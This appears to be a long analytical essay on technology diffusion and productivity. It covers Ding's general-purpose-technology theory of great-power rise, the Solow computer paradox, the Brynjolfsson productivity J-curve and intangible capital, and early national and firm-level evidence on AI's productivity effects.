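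Japan is useful evidence because the two theories predict different outcomes for it. If dominating new industries were enough, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Ding also tests statistically, across a larger group of countries, whether those with a broader supply of software engineers use computers more widely.

The American case fits the productivity figures less well. The American lead appeared so early that Ding is right to credit machine tools rather than electricity. But the ratio of American to British output per worker was roughly flat from 1890 to 1913. If the spread of machine tools put American manufacturing ahead of British manufacturing, most of that effect had come by 1890, in the first half of Ding's period or before it.

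Ding told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that he was explaining only the part technology played in Britain's rise as a great power.

### The reviewers' objections

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, accept that earlier scholars paid too much attention to leading sectors, but they doubt how far Ding's alternative goes. Daniel Drezner argues that the theory works only in hindsight, because a government can't prepare for the next general-purpose technology unless it can recognise one. If the benefits take decades, he adds, the contest may be settled long before anyone in office notices. Ding replies that patents offer early clues, because a general-purpose technology turns up in inventions from many fields. On politicians' short horizons, he says that his job was to find out how technology affects the rise of great powers,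 and that politicians are responsible for acting on it.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a problem of circular reasoning. If we call a country's training system effective because the technology spread there, we can't then use that system to explain the spread. They ask Ding to say in advance which arrangements should work. Ding concedes that he doesn't, but replies that training has kept the same function as its form has changed, from evening lectures to computer science degrees. This only partly answers the objection, though he also suggests that decentralised education systems may adapt better, which would be easier to test.

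David Kang's simpler explanation for Japan is that it had too few people to match the American economy. China, with four times the American population, could match it with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. Japan was a serious challenger in the early 1990s, when its economy reached 71% of the size of the American one and its output per person about 85% of the American level. By his figures, China's economy is now about 65% of the size of the American one, and China is further behind in efficiency than Japan was. This answers Kang's claim about China better than his claim about Japan, because Japan's smaller population would have limited its total output however well it used computers.

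Ristuccia and Solomou also object to general-purpose technology theory as a whole, which they think puts too much weight on how widely a technology spreads and too little on how much and how quickly each user gains. Britain in the 1930s is a difficult case for Ding for the same reason. Electricity spread quickly through British industry, but the gains were less than half the size of the American ones.

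### What is a head start worth?

The American figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose two identical countries each go through a surge like that of the 1920s, with TFP growth rising from 0.7% to 5.3% a year for ten years, and one of them starts six months earlier. Its greatest advantage in output from the same capital and labour would be:

(5.3 − 0.7) × 0.5 ≈ 2.3%

A ten-year head start would give the leader an advantage in output of about 56%. That might matter a great deal in a contest between great powers if the leader used it before the second country had its own surge, whereas a 2% advantage would hardly decide one. Either advantage would shrink after the second country's surge.

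A few months' lead in invention would have mattered even less, because a country could invent first and adopt late, as Britain did. The historical cases therefore support Ding's advice to pay more attention to adoption than to small differences at the frontier. But they don't show that a lead in adoption is decisive, since Britain still built its grid, installed motors and got part of the gains despite trailing the United States by ten to fifteen years.

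Britain could buy what it needed because electrical companies sold their equipment abroad, and Henry Ford deliberately publicised the engineering behind his assembly line. A government that regards AI as a weapon may be much less willing to sell or share it. Electric motors made better factory layouts possible, but people had to design those layouts and invent better motors. Ding told The New Bazaar in 2024 that it was reasonable to think AI might differ here, because it could help to build better AI. He still expected it to take decades to spread, since people would have to deploy it, monitor it and reorganise their work around it. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might replace workers so quickly that it drives its own diffusion. If it did, the gap of ten to fifteen years between Britain and the United States would be a poor guide to how long a rival has to respond.

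## Why did computers take so long to raise productivity?

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", which economists came to call the Solow paradox. Official figures in *Economic Statistics, the New Economy, and the Productivity Slowdown* (Triplett, 1999) put the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) in American businesses outside farming at 1.9% a year from 1949 to 1973, and only 0.2% a year after that. Yet the stock of computers grew by between 18% and 37% a year from 1970 to 1993, according to *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994).

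The paradox contains two questions: why productivity growth slowed, and why computers did not speed it up again. Computers can hardly have caused the slowdown, because they made up less than 1% of business capital in 1970. Some of the best-known explanations apply only to the second question.

### Were there enough computers to matter?

The first and simplest of the common explanations listed in Triplett (1998), *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, is that computers were not "everywhere" in any economically meaningful sense. Oliner and Sichel found that computers made up 0.8% of the value of all business equipment and buildings in 1970, 1.8% in 1985 and 2.0% in 1993. The share rose so little because computer prices were falling by 11 to 19% a year, so firms got far more computing power without a large increase in the dollar value of the computers they owned.

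A small share limits what computers can add to growth:

contribution to output growth = computers' share of income × growth of the computer stock

Oliner and Sichel estimated that computers contributed 0.16 percentage points to annual output growth between 1970 and 1992. Since the stock of computers grew about 28% a year on average, this implies that computers earned roughly 0.6% of business income. Including software and the staff who ran the computers might double the contribution, to about 0.3 points. It stayed small even when they assumed that computers earned unusually high returns or produced a lot of output that official statistics missed.

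The British economic historian Nicholas Crafts went further, calculating that information technology (IT) contributed more to American growth over 25 years than steam had over a comparable period, and at least as much as electricity. He thought the true paradox was "why more should have been expected" of IT (quoted in Econlib, 2007).

I find this convincing as an answer to Solow's complaint about the 1980s.

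This explanation does not address why TFP growth had collapsed, and it proved a poor guide to the 1990s. In 1994, Oliner and Sichel expected that rapid growth in computer purchases would probably not produce a big pickup in output growth, but one began about a year later. In 2000, they summed up their earlier finding as no puzzle, "just unrealistic expectations". By then, real business investment in computers had more than quadrupled in five years.

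### Did the statistics miss the gains?

Statisticians estimate real output by dividing the value of sales by a price index. If the index overstates inflation, it understates output, and productivity with it. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, worked out how much of the slowdown such errors could explain. On his measure, TFP growth fell from 1.45% a year in 1929–66 to 0.04% in 1966–89. An official inquiry, the Boskin Commission, had concluded that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. David thought the error in the prices used for output might be only half as large, but he allowed for the whole of it:

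0.04 + 1.1 = 1.14% a year

Even this generous correction leaves a slowdown of 0.3 points. It also assumes that statisticians measured prices correctly until 1966 and incorrectly after that. If they had made the same error all along, both growth rates would rise by the same amount and the slowdown would not shrink.

Mismeasurement can therefore explain the slowdown only if it got worse. It may have, because industries whose output is hard to measure, such as construction, trade, finance and other services, grew from about 50% to 60% of private output. But this shift accounts for less than 12% of the slowdown in output per hour. The arrival of many new products is a better candidate. Price indexes usually include a new product only after it has sold widely, so they miss its steepest fall in price. David estimates that new products may have risen from 9% to 46% of an average supermarket's range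 between 1975 and 1992. Triplett objected that the number of new products had grown more slowly since 1972 than before, and David replied that old products were also disappearing faster. This effect could be substantial, but it is much harder to estimate than the others.

### Did firms have to reorganise first?

David preferred the explanation he had given for electric motors, that firms needed years to reorganise around the new technology. He thought the personal computer had made this harder. In the 1970s many offices bought machines built only for word processing. General-purpose computers replaced them in the mid-1980s because they were more flexible, but somebody had to adapt the new computers to each job, and even a business letter now involved style sheets, file servers and backups. Owning one could cost a business ten times its purchase price, and many ended up as expensive terminals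 for the company's old mainframe.

The best evidence on reorganisation comes from individual firms. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) followed about 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. A market-research company had surveyed the firms' sites and valued their computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt calculated each firm's TFP growth without counting computers as an input, then tested whether it was higher in firms whose computer stock had grown faster. They repeated the test for changes over each length of time from one to seven years.

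The cost of computers was about 1% of the value of these firms' output. If computers earned a normal return, 10% more of them should have raised output by about 0.1%.

| Years over which change is measured | Extra output from 10% more computers | Same, adjusted for reverse causation | Observations (basic estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 3,936 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.28% | 3,364 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.34% | 2,775 |
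| 4 | 0.23% | 0.23% | 2,190 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.19% | 1,606 |
| 6 | 0.24% | 0.23% | 1,020 |
| 7 | 0.28% | 0.36% | 488 |

In the basic estimates from an earlier version of *Computing Productivity*, computers earned a normal return over one year and more than twice that over four years or longer. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the difference to changes in work and organisation that firms made over several years. In the published version (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003), they used data on 527 firms and found that computers contributed up to five times as much over five to seven years as over one.

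One wholesaler installed a computerised inventory system and then restructured how it handled stock. Its total factor productivity grew by more than 9% a quarter. It held much less of each product but used the freed space to carry a wider range of products, so its total inventory hardly changed and did not reflect the improvement.

The pattern does not hold at three years, and the seven-year estimate is imprecise. Firms may also buy more computers because they are already successful. To address this, Brynjolfsson and Hitt predicted computer purchases from things that should not depend on a firm's recent success, such as energy prices and how far it had already networked its machines. With this adjustment, the five-year return is no higher than the one-year return. Errors in counting computers could also make returns appear to rise over longer periods, because they distort short-run changes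 most and would make the early returns look too low. The study is therefore stronger evidence that computers had high returns than that those returns took years to arrive.

Unrecorded spending could also explain the high returns. After allowing for miscounted computers and support staff, Brynjolfsson and Hitt calculate that the return would be normal if firms had spent a further $6.50, unrecorded, for every dollar of computers. They think this is far more than firms would have spent on software and similar items alone, so some of it could be the cost of reorganising.

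These firms were gaining from computers while national productivity growth was still poor. Part of the reason is that one firm's gain can be its rival's loss. Customers also received benefits that official statistics recorded badly. When several banks installed cash machines at once, for example, none gained much of an advantage, but their customers no longer had to queue.

### The boom, and where it came from

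American productivity growth picked up in about 1995. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) cites figures showing that output per hour grew 1.3% a year from 1980 to 1995 and 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2006.

According to Brynjolfsson and Hitt, the economist Robert Gordon argued in 1999 that there was little sign of faster productivity growth among firms that used computers, as opposed to those that made them. National TFP can rise even so, because a chip factory that makes much better chips with the same staff raises it even if the chips don't make its customers more productive.

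The early data largely supported him. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) traced much of the TFP gain to the industries producing IT, while finance, insurance, property and other services continued to lag. Oliner and Sichel later estimated that IT accounted for 0.36 points of a 0.41-point acceleration in TFP growth (reported in Chicago Fed 2003).

A comparison with Europe weakens Gordon's case. European productivity growth fell from 2.3% a year to 1.4% over the same two periods, although Europe's IT-producing industries sped up about as much as America's did. The difference between the two regions was mainly in industries that used IT heavily, especially wholesale, retail and finance. Bloom and colleagues suspect that some of the gains in finance were illusory, because of the financial crisis that followed, but they think the gains in wholesale and retail were real.

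The boom lasted about a decade. Growth began to return to more normal rates after 2005, when IT prices were falling more slowly.

### Why did American firms gain more?

European firms could buy IT at roughly the same prices as American ones. To test whether the American advantage came from the country or from how its firms were run, Bloom and colleagues studied American-owned workplaces in Europe. Their first dataset covered more than 11,000 British workplaces between 1995 and 2003. In industries that used IT heavily, doubling the IT stock went with 4.9% higher productivity in American-owned workplaces and 1.2% in others, including those owned by other foreign multinationals. In other industries, American ownership made no clear difference.

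British workplaces taken over by American companies got more from IT in the second and third years after the takeover, with no clear improvement in the first. Before the takeover, they had got no more from IT than other workplaces that later changed hands, which suggests that American companies weren't simply buying the workplaces that were already best at using it. The number of takeovers was fairly small, but the delay is what one would expect if the new owners had to reorganise first.

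Bloom and colleagues interviewed managers to find out what the owners changed, and matched the interviews to data on 720 firms in seven European countries. Interviewers scored how each firm hired, promoted and rewarded people and dealt with poor performers, without telling the managers they were being scored. Firms with higher scores got more from their computers. Once the researchers allowed for this, the extra return in American-owned firms fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Other management practices, such as setting targets, had no comparable effect. David and Wright had offered a similar explanation for America's greater gains from electricity but had no such measurements to test it.

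Bloom and colleagues estimate how much of the gap between the two economies this could explain. IT per worker was growing about 22% a year, American-owned workplaces got an extra 3.7% from each doubling or similar proportional increase, and IT-intensive industries employed about half of all workers:

0.22 × 3.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.4 percentage points a year

That is about half of the difference in productivity growth. The estimate assumes that American firms at home had the same advantage as their British branches. Europe also had less IT per hour worked, though better-managed firms may have bought more IT because they could do more with it.

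### How long was the delay?

Computers, like electricity, were a general-purpose technology that spread for years before national productivity growth rose. The boom that followed was shorter than the one usually credited to electricity. David and Wright think the surge of the 1920s helped launch an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. The contrast may be exaggerated, because on David's measure TFP in the whole economy grew only slightly faster from 1929 to 1966 than from 1890 to 1929.

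The two cases do not give a standard length for the adoption lag. Computers took 35 years to produce a national boom if we count from the mainframes of about 1960, but about ten if we count from the spread of personal computers in the mid-1980s. The large American firms in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's basic estimates saw higher returns after about four years, and British workplaces under new American owners saw them after about two. These owners already knew how to organise a business around IT, so they did not have to repeat the years of trial and error behind that knowledge, but they still needed more than a few months to put it into practice.

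## How does the productivity J-curve work, and what does it measure?

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) worked out how leaving out intangible capital affects productivity figures. Official accounts usually treat retraining or a new workshop layout as a running cost, so they don't count it as output when a firm produces it or as capital afterwards.

While firms are building intangible capital, their workers and machines therefore seem to produce less than they do. Once that capital is in use, output rises without a matching rise in recorded inputs. Plotted over time, the error in measured TFP growth falls below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. The economist Larry Summers pointed out the resemblance to an older J-curve in trade. When a country's currency falls, its trade balance first worsens, because imports cost more, and then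 improves as buyers switch away from them.

### The equation for the error

Ordinary growth accounting assumes that an economy produces its output, Y, from capital, K, and labour, L:

Y = A × F(K, L)

A is TFP, and F is the rule that turns inputs into output. Doubling both inputs doubles output. In competitive markets, firms pay each input what it adds to output, so the usual calculation of TFP growth weights each input's growth by its share of income.

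Now suppose the economy also has a stock of intangible capital, U, that no official account records. It belongs on both sides of the equation. Firms use the existing stock to produce goods, which makes it an input, and they add to it each year, which makes the additions an output. If the year's additions are I and each unit is worth φ, then:

Y + φI = A* × F*(K, U, L)

The left side is total output, A* is true TFP, and F* is the rule for combining all three inputs. Call the hidden share of total output η:

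η = φI / (Y + φI)

True TFP growth is the growth of total output minus the growth of K, L and U, each weighted by its share of total output. It differs from measured TFP growth for three reasons.

Measured output is a fraction, 1 − η, of total output, where η is the hidden share. When η rises, measured output grows more slowly than total output, and the difference between their growth rates is the growth rate of 1 − η. At the bakery, staff who leave the ovens to plan a new schedule may be as productive as ever, but there is less bread to sell.

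Capital and labour also have smaller shares of total output than of measured output. Wages and payments for machinery are the same in both calculations, but dividing them by total output, which is larger, makes each share smaller by the fraction η. The ordinary calculation therefore subtracts too much for growth in hours and equipment. If hidden investment is 4% of total output, about 4% of the growth from extra hours and equipment went into building it, and the accounts include those inputs but omit the investment they produced.

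Finally, the ordinary calculation doesn't subtract the contribution of intangible capital. When the bakery's new schedule helps it sell more bread, the calculation can't attribute the extra loaves to any recorded input, so it counts them as TFP growth.

Adding the three effects gives the central equation of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, their equation (9):

error = − η × (capital's share × growth of K + labour's share × growth of L)
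 + (1 − η) × (intangibles' share × growth of U)
 + growth of (1 − η)

The error is measured TFP growth minus true TFP growth, so a negative error means the official figure is too low. All the shares in this equation are shares of measured output.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical economy, ordinary capital and labour add 2 percentage points a year to growth. In an early year, firms start reorganising around a new technology, and hidden investment rises from 2% to 4% of total output. Their existing intangible capital earns 1% of measured output and is growing by 30% a year. Some years later, hidden investment is steady at 4%, and intangible capital earns 8% of measured output and is growing by 10% a year.

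| Source of error | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs build hidden capital | −0.03 × 2 = −0.06 | −0.04 × 2 = −0.08 |
| Hidden capital produces recorded output | 0.97 × 0.01 × 30 = +0.29 | 0.96 × 0.08 × 10 = +0.77 |
| The hidden share of output changes | 0.96 / 0.98 − 1 = −2.04% | 0 |
| **Error, in percentage points** | **−1.8** | **+0.7** |

(The early year uses the average hidden share, 3%, in the first two rows.)

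If true TFP growth were 1.5% in both years, the official figures would be −0.3% and then 2.2%, which would look like a slump followed by a boom.

Nearly all of the early error comes from the change in the hidden share. If that share had already been steady at 4% in the early year, with everything else the same, measured growth would have been about 0.2 points too high. The dip therefore depends on firms devoting a growing share of their effort to reorganising. It can end as soon as that share stops growing, which may be well before the reorganisation has produced its benefits.

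The doubling from 2% to 4% in one year is deliberately steep. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that changes in the hidden share might shift measured growth by a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

The error in measured productivity growth fades in the long run. If hidden investment, hidden capital and ordinary capital all grow at the same rate, the official growth figure is almost right, however much capital is hidden. The error in the level of productivity takes longer to disappear, because it takes several years of overstated growth to offset the earlier understatement.

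### How share prices reveal hidden capital

The equation requires an estimate of investment that nobody has recorded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get it from the stock market, using an idea that Robert Hall developed in *The Stock Market and Capital Accumulation* (2001). A company's market value measures all its capital, including the part missing from its accounts, if the company buys capital until buying more would bring no further benefit and its shares and debt are together worth as much as its capital.

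Suppose a company owns $100 million of computers and has spent $50 million training people to use them. Its balance sheet lists only the computers. An informed investor should pay $150 million, since a competitor would have to spend that much to reach the same position. The ratio of market value to the replacement cost of recorded assets, here 1.5, is called Tobin's q.

Real companies own many kinds of assets, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each kind adds to market value. They had about 269,000 annual observations of American listed companies from 1962 to 2017:

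market value = constant + a × total recorded assets + b × research and development (R&D) capital

They built each company's R&D capital from its past spending. The coefficient on ordinary assets, a, was almost exactly 1, so investors valued a dollar of them at about a dollar. The coefficient on R&D capital, b, was between 1.5 and 2.8, depending on what else the regression included. A value of 2 means each dollar of R&D capital goes with two dollars of market value, one for the R&D itself and about one for unseen capital that companies tend to build alongside it, perhaps the factory changes and sales training a new product needs.

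They call this coefficient the intangible multiplier. It also includes adjustment costs, such as the output a company loses while it installs new equipment. A competitor would have to bear those costs too, so they count as part of what the company has built.

For computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no similar company data, so they assumed a multiplier of 10. An early study by Brynjolfsson and Yang, *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, had used eight years of data on more than 1,000 American firms and found that an extra dollar of computers was associated with up to ten dollars of market value. In *Intangible Assets*, Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002) later estimated about $12, with a standard error of $4, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about $4 to $20.

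They also needed a version of the equation that suits official data. Statisticians rarely observe what capital earns, so they credit it with all the income that labour does not receive, which includes whatever intangible capital earned. Assuming that hidden capital grows at the same rate as ordinary capital, the correction becomes:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital)

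### How large is the hidden part?

With a multiplier of 10 for computers and software, adjusted American TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Most of the difference comes from software, which raised the level by more than 12% at the start of 2017. Computer hardware added about 3% by the end of 2016.

R&D barely changed adjusted TFP, lowering it by 1.6% by the end of 2017, even though companies spend heavily on R&D and its multiplier is well above 1. Companies have invested in R&D fairly steadily for decades, so the hidden capital they were building roughly offset the hidden capital they were using. Software spending, by contrast, usually grew much faster than other investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that software's J-curve had begun in the 1990s and that the country was still building hidden capital in 2017.

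| | Official | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Annual TFP growth, 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 2.20% |
| Annual TFP growth, 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.71% |
| Slowdown, in percentage points | 1.23 | 1.49 |

These estimates don't support the common claim that the J-curve explains why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. Adjusting for hidden investment raises growth in both periods, but more in the first, which makes the slowdown slightly larger. Hidden investment could explain the slowdown only if each dollar of software had come with more hidden capital after 2004 than before.

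The 15.9% also depends heavily on the assumed multiplier of 10, which implies nine unrecorded dollars for every recorded one. With a multiplier of 5, the adjustment would be a little under half as large, and with a multiplier of 2, about a ninth as large. Some evidence for a high multiplier doesn't rely on share prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's estimate of $6.50 of unrecorded spending per dollar of computers implies a multiplier of 7.5, which would make the adjustment about a quarter smaller than a multiplier of 10 does.

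The assumption that hidden capital grew only as fast as ordinary capital also pushes the estimate up. If hidden investment in software grew unusually fast for two decades, the stock of hidden capital probably did too, and some of what looks like TFP growth came from that stock. For example, if hidden capital earned 5% of measured output and grew 5 points a year faster than ordinary capital, true TFP growth would be about 0.25 points a year lower than the simplified equation implies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that hidden investment in software made measured TFP growth 0.3 points a year too low in late 2016, so a correction of this size would remove most of that gap.

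Hidden capital still matters. A plausible range for the 2017 adjustment is from a few per cent of TFP to perhaps 15%. The abstract of the published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) repeats the single figure of 15.9%, which is close to the top of that range.

### Is the United States unusual?

Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the method to listed companies in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 2006 to 2020. They estimated the multiplier for software instead of assuming it, and added organisational capital, calculated from companies' overhead spending.

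They found a large error only in the United States. Official figures there understated TFP growth by up to 1.4 points a year because of software, and by 1.6 points in 2019 because of all three kinds of intangible capital combined. In Britain and Germany the error from software stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period. The closest to a complete J was for organisational capital in Britain, where official figures understated growth by up to 0.8 points and then overstated it after 2018. American figures understated growth for almost the whole period, so even there the data contain only the first half of the curve.

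If these estimates are right, the American lead in productivity over the other four countries is larger than official statistics suggest. Bounfour and colleagues think that European and Japanese firms have avoided expensive changes to their own organisations and rely on software that American companies paid to develop.

The software data are weak, however. Bounfour and colleagues estimated how much software each company owned instead of observing it. They multiplied the company's total assets by its industry's average ratio of software to total assets, then added an estimate of subscriptions based on a Japanese survey. Some national multipliers also came out below 1, which would mean that investors valued an asset at less than it cost. The researchers treated these results as anomalies and replaced them with the multiplier for all five countries together. They report that their conclusions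 hold if they set those multipliers to exactly 1, which would mean no hidden investment, but a method that discards results below 1 is still bound to find some hidden capital.

### Can investors see what accountants can't?

The approach depends on share prices being roughly right. Bond and Cummins (2000), in *The Stock Market and Investment in the New Economy*, called the approach's logic circular. Poor accounting for intangible capital makes companies hard to value, yet the approach assumes investors value them correctly and uses those valuations to measure the intangible capital.

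Their best-known example is Coca-Cola. In 1982 the company's market value was about equal to its tangible assets, which would make its secret formula and brand worth nothing. By 1998 the ratio of market value to tangible assets was above 34, so the formula and brand would have been worth more than 33 times the tangible assets. Microsoft's ratio fell by more than half in 1990 and more than doubled the next year, but it is hard to believe that the company lost most of its know-how and regained it that quickly.

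Bond and Cummins tested whether share prices followed companies' prospects by calculating a second ratio from the profits that analysts expected. Their sample grew from about 300 companies in 1982 to more than 1,000 in 1998. The average ratio based on share prices rose from about 0.7 to 3.0, while the ratio based on forecasts rose from about 0.5 to 1.5. The correlation between the annual growth rates of the two averages was only 0.14. Investors may have been more far-sighted than the analysts, but the stock market was also approaching the end of the dot-com boom.

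Cummins (2004), in *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital*, then tried to estimate intangible capital while allowing for mispricing by investors. He found no appreciable intangible capital associated with R&D or advertising, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues later reported a coefficient of about 2 for R&D. Information technology did create intangible capital, which earned 72% a year, a very high return but much lower than earlier studies had implied. Cummins could reproduce their larger figures by ignoring the possibility that investors overvalue companies with a lot of intangible capital.

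Cummins also gives the example of Yahoo. By the share-price method, its intangible capital was worth more than $100 billion in 2000 and less than a third of that in 2003. He concedes that the fall need not be a flaw in the method, because the company's prospects may really have worsened. But growth accounting requires a measure of how much capital a company has built, and Yahoo's trained staff and software could lose most of their market value in three years even if most of them were still there.

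A bubble would affect the R&D and software estimates differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues let the R&D multiplier vary from year to year, so boom prices feed directly into it, but R&D hardly changes their result. They held the software multiplier at 10 throughout, so the 1999 boom can't have created a spike in their adjusted figures. However, 10 could be too high in every year if the studies behind it used inflated prices.

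The model assumes perfect competition, but investors will also pay extra for a company with market power, which can charge high prices because it has few competitors. *Rents and Intangible Capital* (Crouzet and Eberly, 2023) divides the gap between companies' valuations and their investment into three parts: intangible capital, extra profits earned on physical capital, and extra profits earned on intangible capital. Both intangible parts matter, particularly in fast-growing sectors. Hidden capital is therefore a substantial part of the gap but not all of it, and a multiplier that ignores market power will be too high.

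The method can also miss intangible capital, because it detects such capital only if companies with more of some recorded asset also tend to have more of it. A hospital that reorganised its wards without buying much software would contribute nothing to the estimate. Results from listed companies also may not apply to the whole economy. *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2019) estimates that intangible capital linked to information technology made up about a quarter of firms' total assets by 2016, but that a small group of "superstar" firms owned a disproportionate share of it. A multiplier based on those firms would exaggerate how much intangible capital an ordinary employer has built.

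They also found that companies using AI had high market values before they had higher revenue or productivity. The J-curve predicts this if investors recognise hidden capital early, but a bubble would look the same, and share prices alone aren't enough to distinguish the two until it is clear whether the profits will arrive.

### Weak statistics can hide real gains

The J-curve describes an error in the statistics, so true productivity may be growing steadily while official TFP falls. A country with poor TFP growth may be getting nothing from a new technology, or building a lot of capital that its statisticians don't count.

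This ambiguity affects current arguments about AI. Analysts watch TFP because, as RAND points out, a temporary surge in capital spending can raise output per worker without an improvement in innovation. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that slower growth in labour input can explain the whole recent American pickup in TFP growth, which leaves technology with a slightly negative contribution. It allows that labour-saving technology might still be at work in one case, if official figures are badly mismeasuring intangible capital. Official figures would mismeasure it in this way during the first part of a J-curve.

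Brookings' *Counting AI* explains why this could easily happen. Companies treat most of what they spend on building models, preparing data and reorganising work around AI as a running cost, so it doesn't add to the recorded capital stock. Price indexes can also miss improvements in quality, so if a company makes an AI model do twice as much at the same recorded cost, official output may not change. Free AI services save people time that isn't counted as output. Better price indexes would help with some of these gaps, but the J-curve equation covers only the missing capital.

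The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth, though. The hidden share of output has to rise by about one percentage point to take one point off measured growth in a single year, and it has to rise by about another point each year to keep doing so.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar calculation for AI. American economic growth averaged 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007 and 2.17% from 2010 to 2017. That 0.55-point difference was worth about $107 billion in 2017. Recorded corporate investment in AI was $26–39 billion in 2016, so hidden investment of roughly three to four times that amount would have filled the gap. They considered this plausible, but it would have filled the gap for only one year. To lower growth by 0.55 points in each of eight years, hidden investment would have had to rise by a similar amount every year, reaching more than 4% of GDP. They acknowledge that AI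 investment before 2017 was too small to explain much of the earlier slowdown.

Early in a J-curve, the output missing from productivity statistics consists of trained staff, new routines and working software. These are real assets, but a government can't use them to supply an army this year. A rival whose official productivity looks poor may therefore still be gaining from AI, but those gains may not yet include extra goods.

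Later in the curve, the official figures overstate productivity growth. In 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson said that the United States was moving into a "harvest phase", according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. If so, his model implies that some of the measured growth is a return on capital that firms built earlier, and that true TFP is growing more slowly than the official figures indicate.

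### The model fixes no length for the delay

The equation contains growth rates and shares of output, but does not specify how long the J-curve lasts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the mathematics does not even require a J shape. They expect one because firms must build a new kind of intangible capital before they can use it, and they say only that the first phase is "possibly of considerable length". Their historical examples range from half a century of stagnant wages in industrialising Britain to the roughly two decades of computing before Solow's remark.

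By the same equation, a faster reorganisation makes the dip in measured growth deeper and shorter. In the worked example, hidden investment rose from 2% to 4% of output in a year, which lowered measured growth by about 2 points. If firms had made the same shift in three months, it would have lowered measured growth in that quarter by the same 2 points, or about 8 points at an annual rate.

Writers choose the length of the J-curve to fit their purpose. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a method for scoring how much companies could gain from AI, cites the J-curve for a lag of 20 to 30 years with major general-purpose technologies. It also applies the curve to individual companies, with costs concentrated in the first 12 to 18 months and gains arriving over 24 to 42 months. The two periods are compatible, because one company can reorganise long before the whole economy does, but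 neither comes from the J-curve model.

The length of the J-curve depends on how quickly firms choose to invest and how much it costs them to hurry. In the version of the model that includes adjustment costs, a company gives up more and more output as it installs capital faster, so it can't copy a competitor immediately. Low interest rates could also prolong the curve by encouraging investments that take longer to pay off. Anyone who uses the J-curve to argue that AI's benefits will take decades therefore needs separate evidence about how expensive it is to reorganise quickly around AI.

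## Is AI showing the same delay?

AI has spread much faster than electric motors or computers did, but its effect on national productivity is still too small to detect confidently. The evidence from individual companies is clearer but mixed. American factories that adopted AI before 2021 lost productivity at first. At one software company, programmers were producing nearly twice as many code changes within ten months. Most of the recent evidence concerns generative AI, which writes text or computer code on request and became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

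### The national figures

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Single-quarter figures are unreliable, and the Bureau first estimated this one at 3.6%. Output per hour was up 2.4% from a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

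Manufacturing output per hour fell 0.1% over the latest year and has grown only 0.3% a year since 2019. The Bureau measures manufacturing output differently, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. If AI is to give a country more drones and ships, manufacturers will have to build them.

Some economists already see a revival in productivity growth. Martin Fleming, in *Q1 2026*, pointed to output per hour that was 2.9% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and Erik Brynjolfsson spoke of a "harvest phase" the same year. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) puts productivity growth in the business sector at 2.5% a year since the start of 2023, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004. A real break might take years to confirm. San Francisco Fed researchers quoted by Fortune (2026)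 noted that the boom of the 1990s became clear in the data only several years later.

It is harder to show that AI caused the improvement. In their review *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They expect large and persistent effects as firms learn to use the technology.

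In July 2026 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that output per hour had grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 and that AI had contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports the estimate. Total growth over that period was about 14%, so AI would account for roughly one-thirtieth of it. Even if AI's entire contribution came after ChatGPT's release, it would have added only about 0.15 points a year.

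Total factor productivity (TFP) looks worse than output per hour. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* data include a correction for utilisation, meaning how hard firms are working the people and machines they already have. A bakery that keeps its ovens on all afternoon to meet extra demand sells more bread per oven, but it hasn't found a better way to bake. Averaging the four quarters to mid-2026 gives:

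adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilisation = 1.1 − 1.5 = −0.4%

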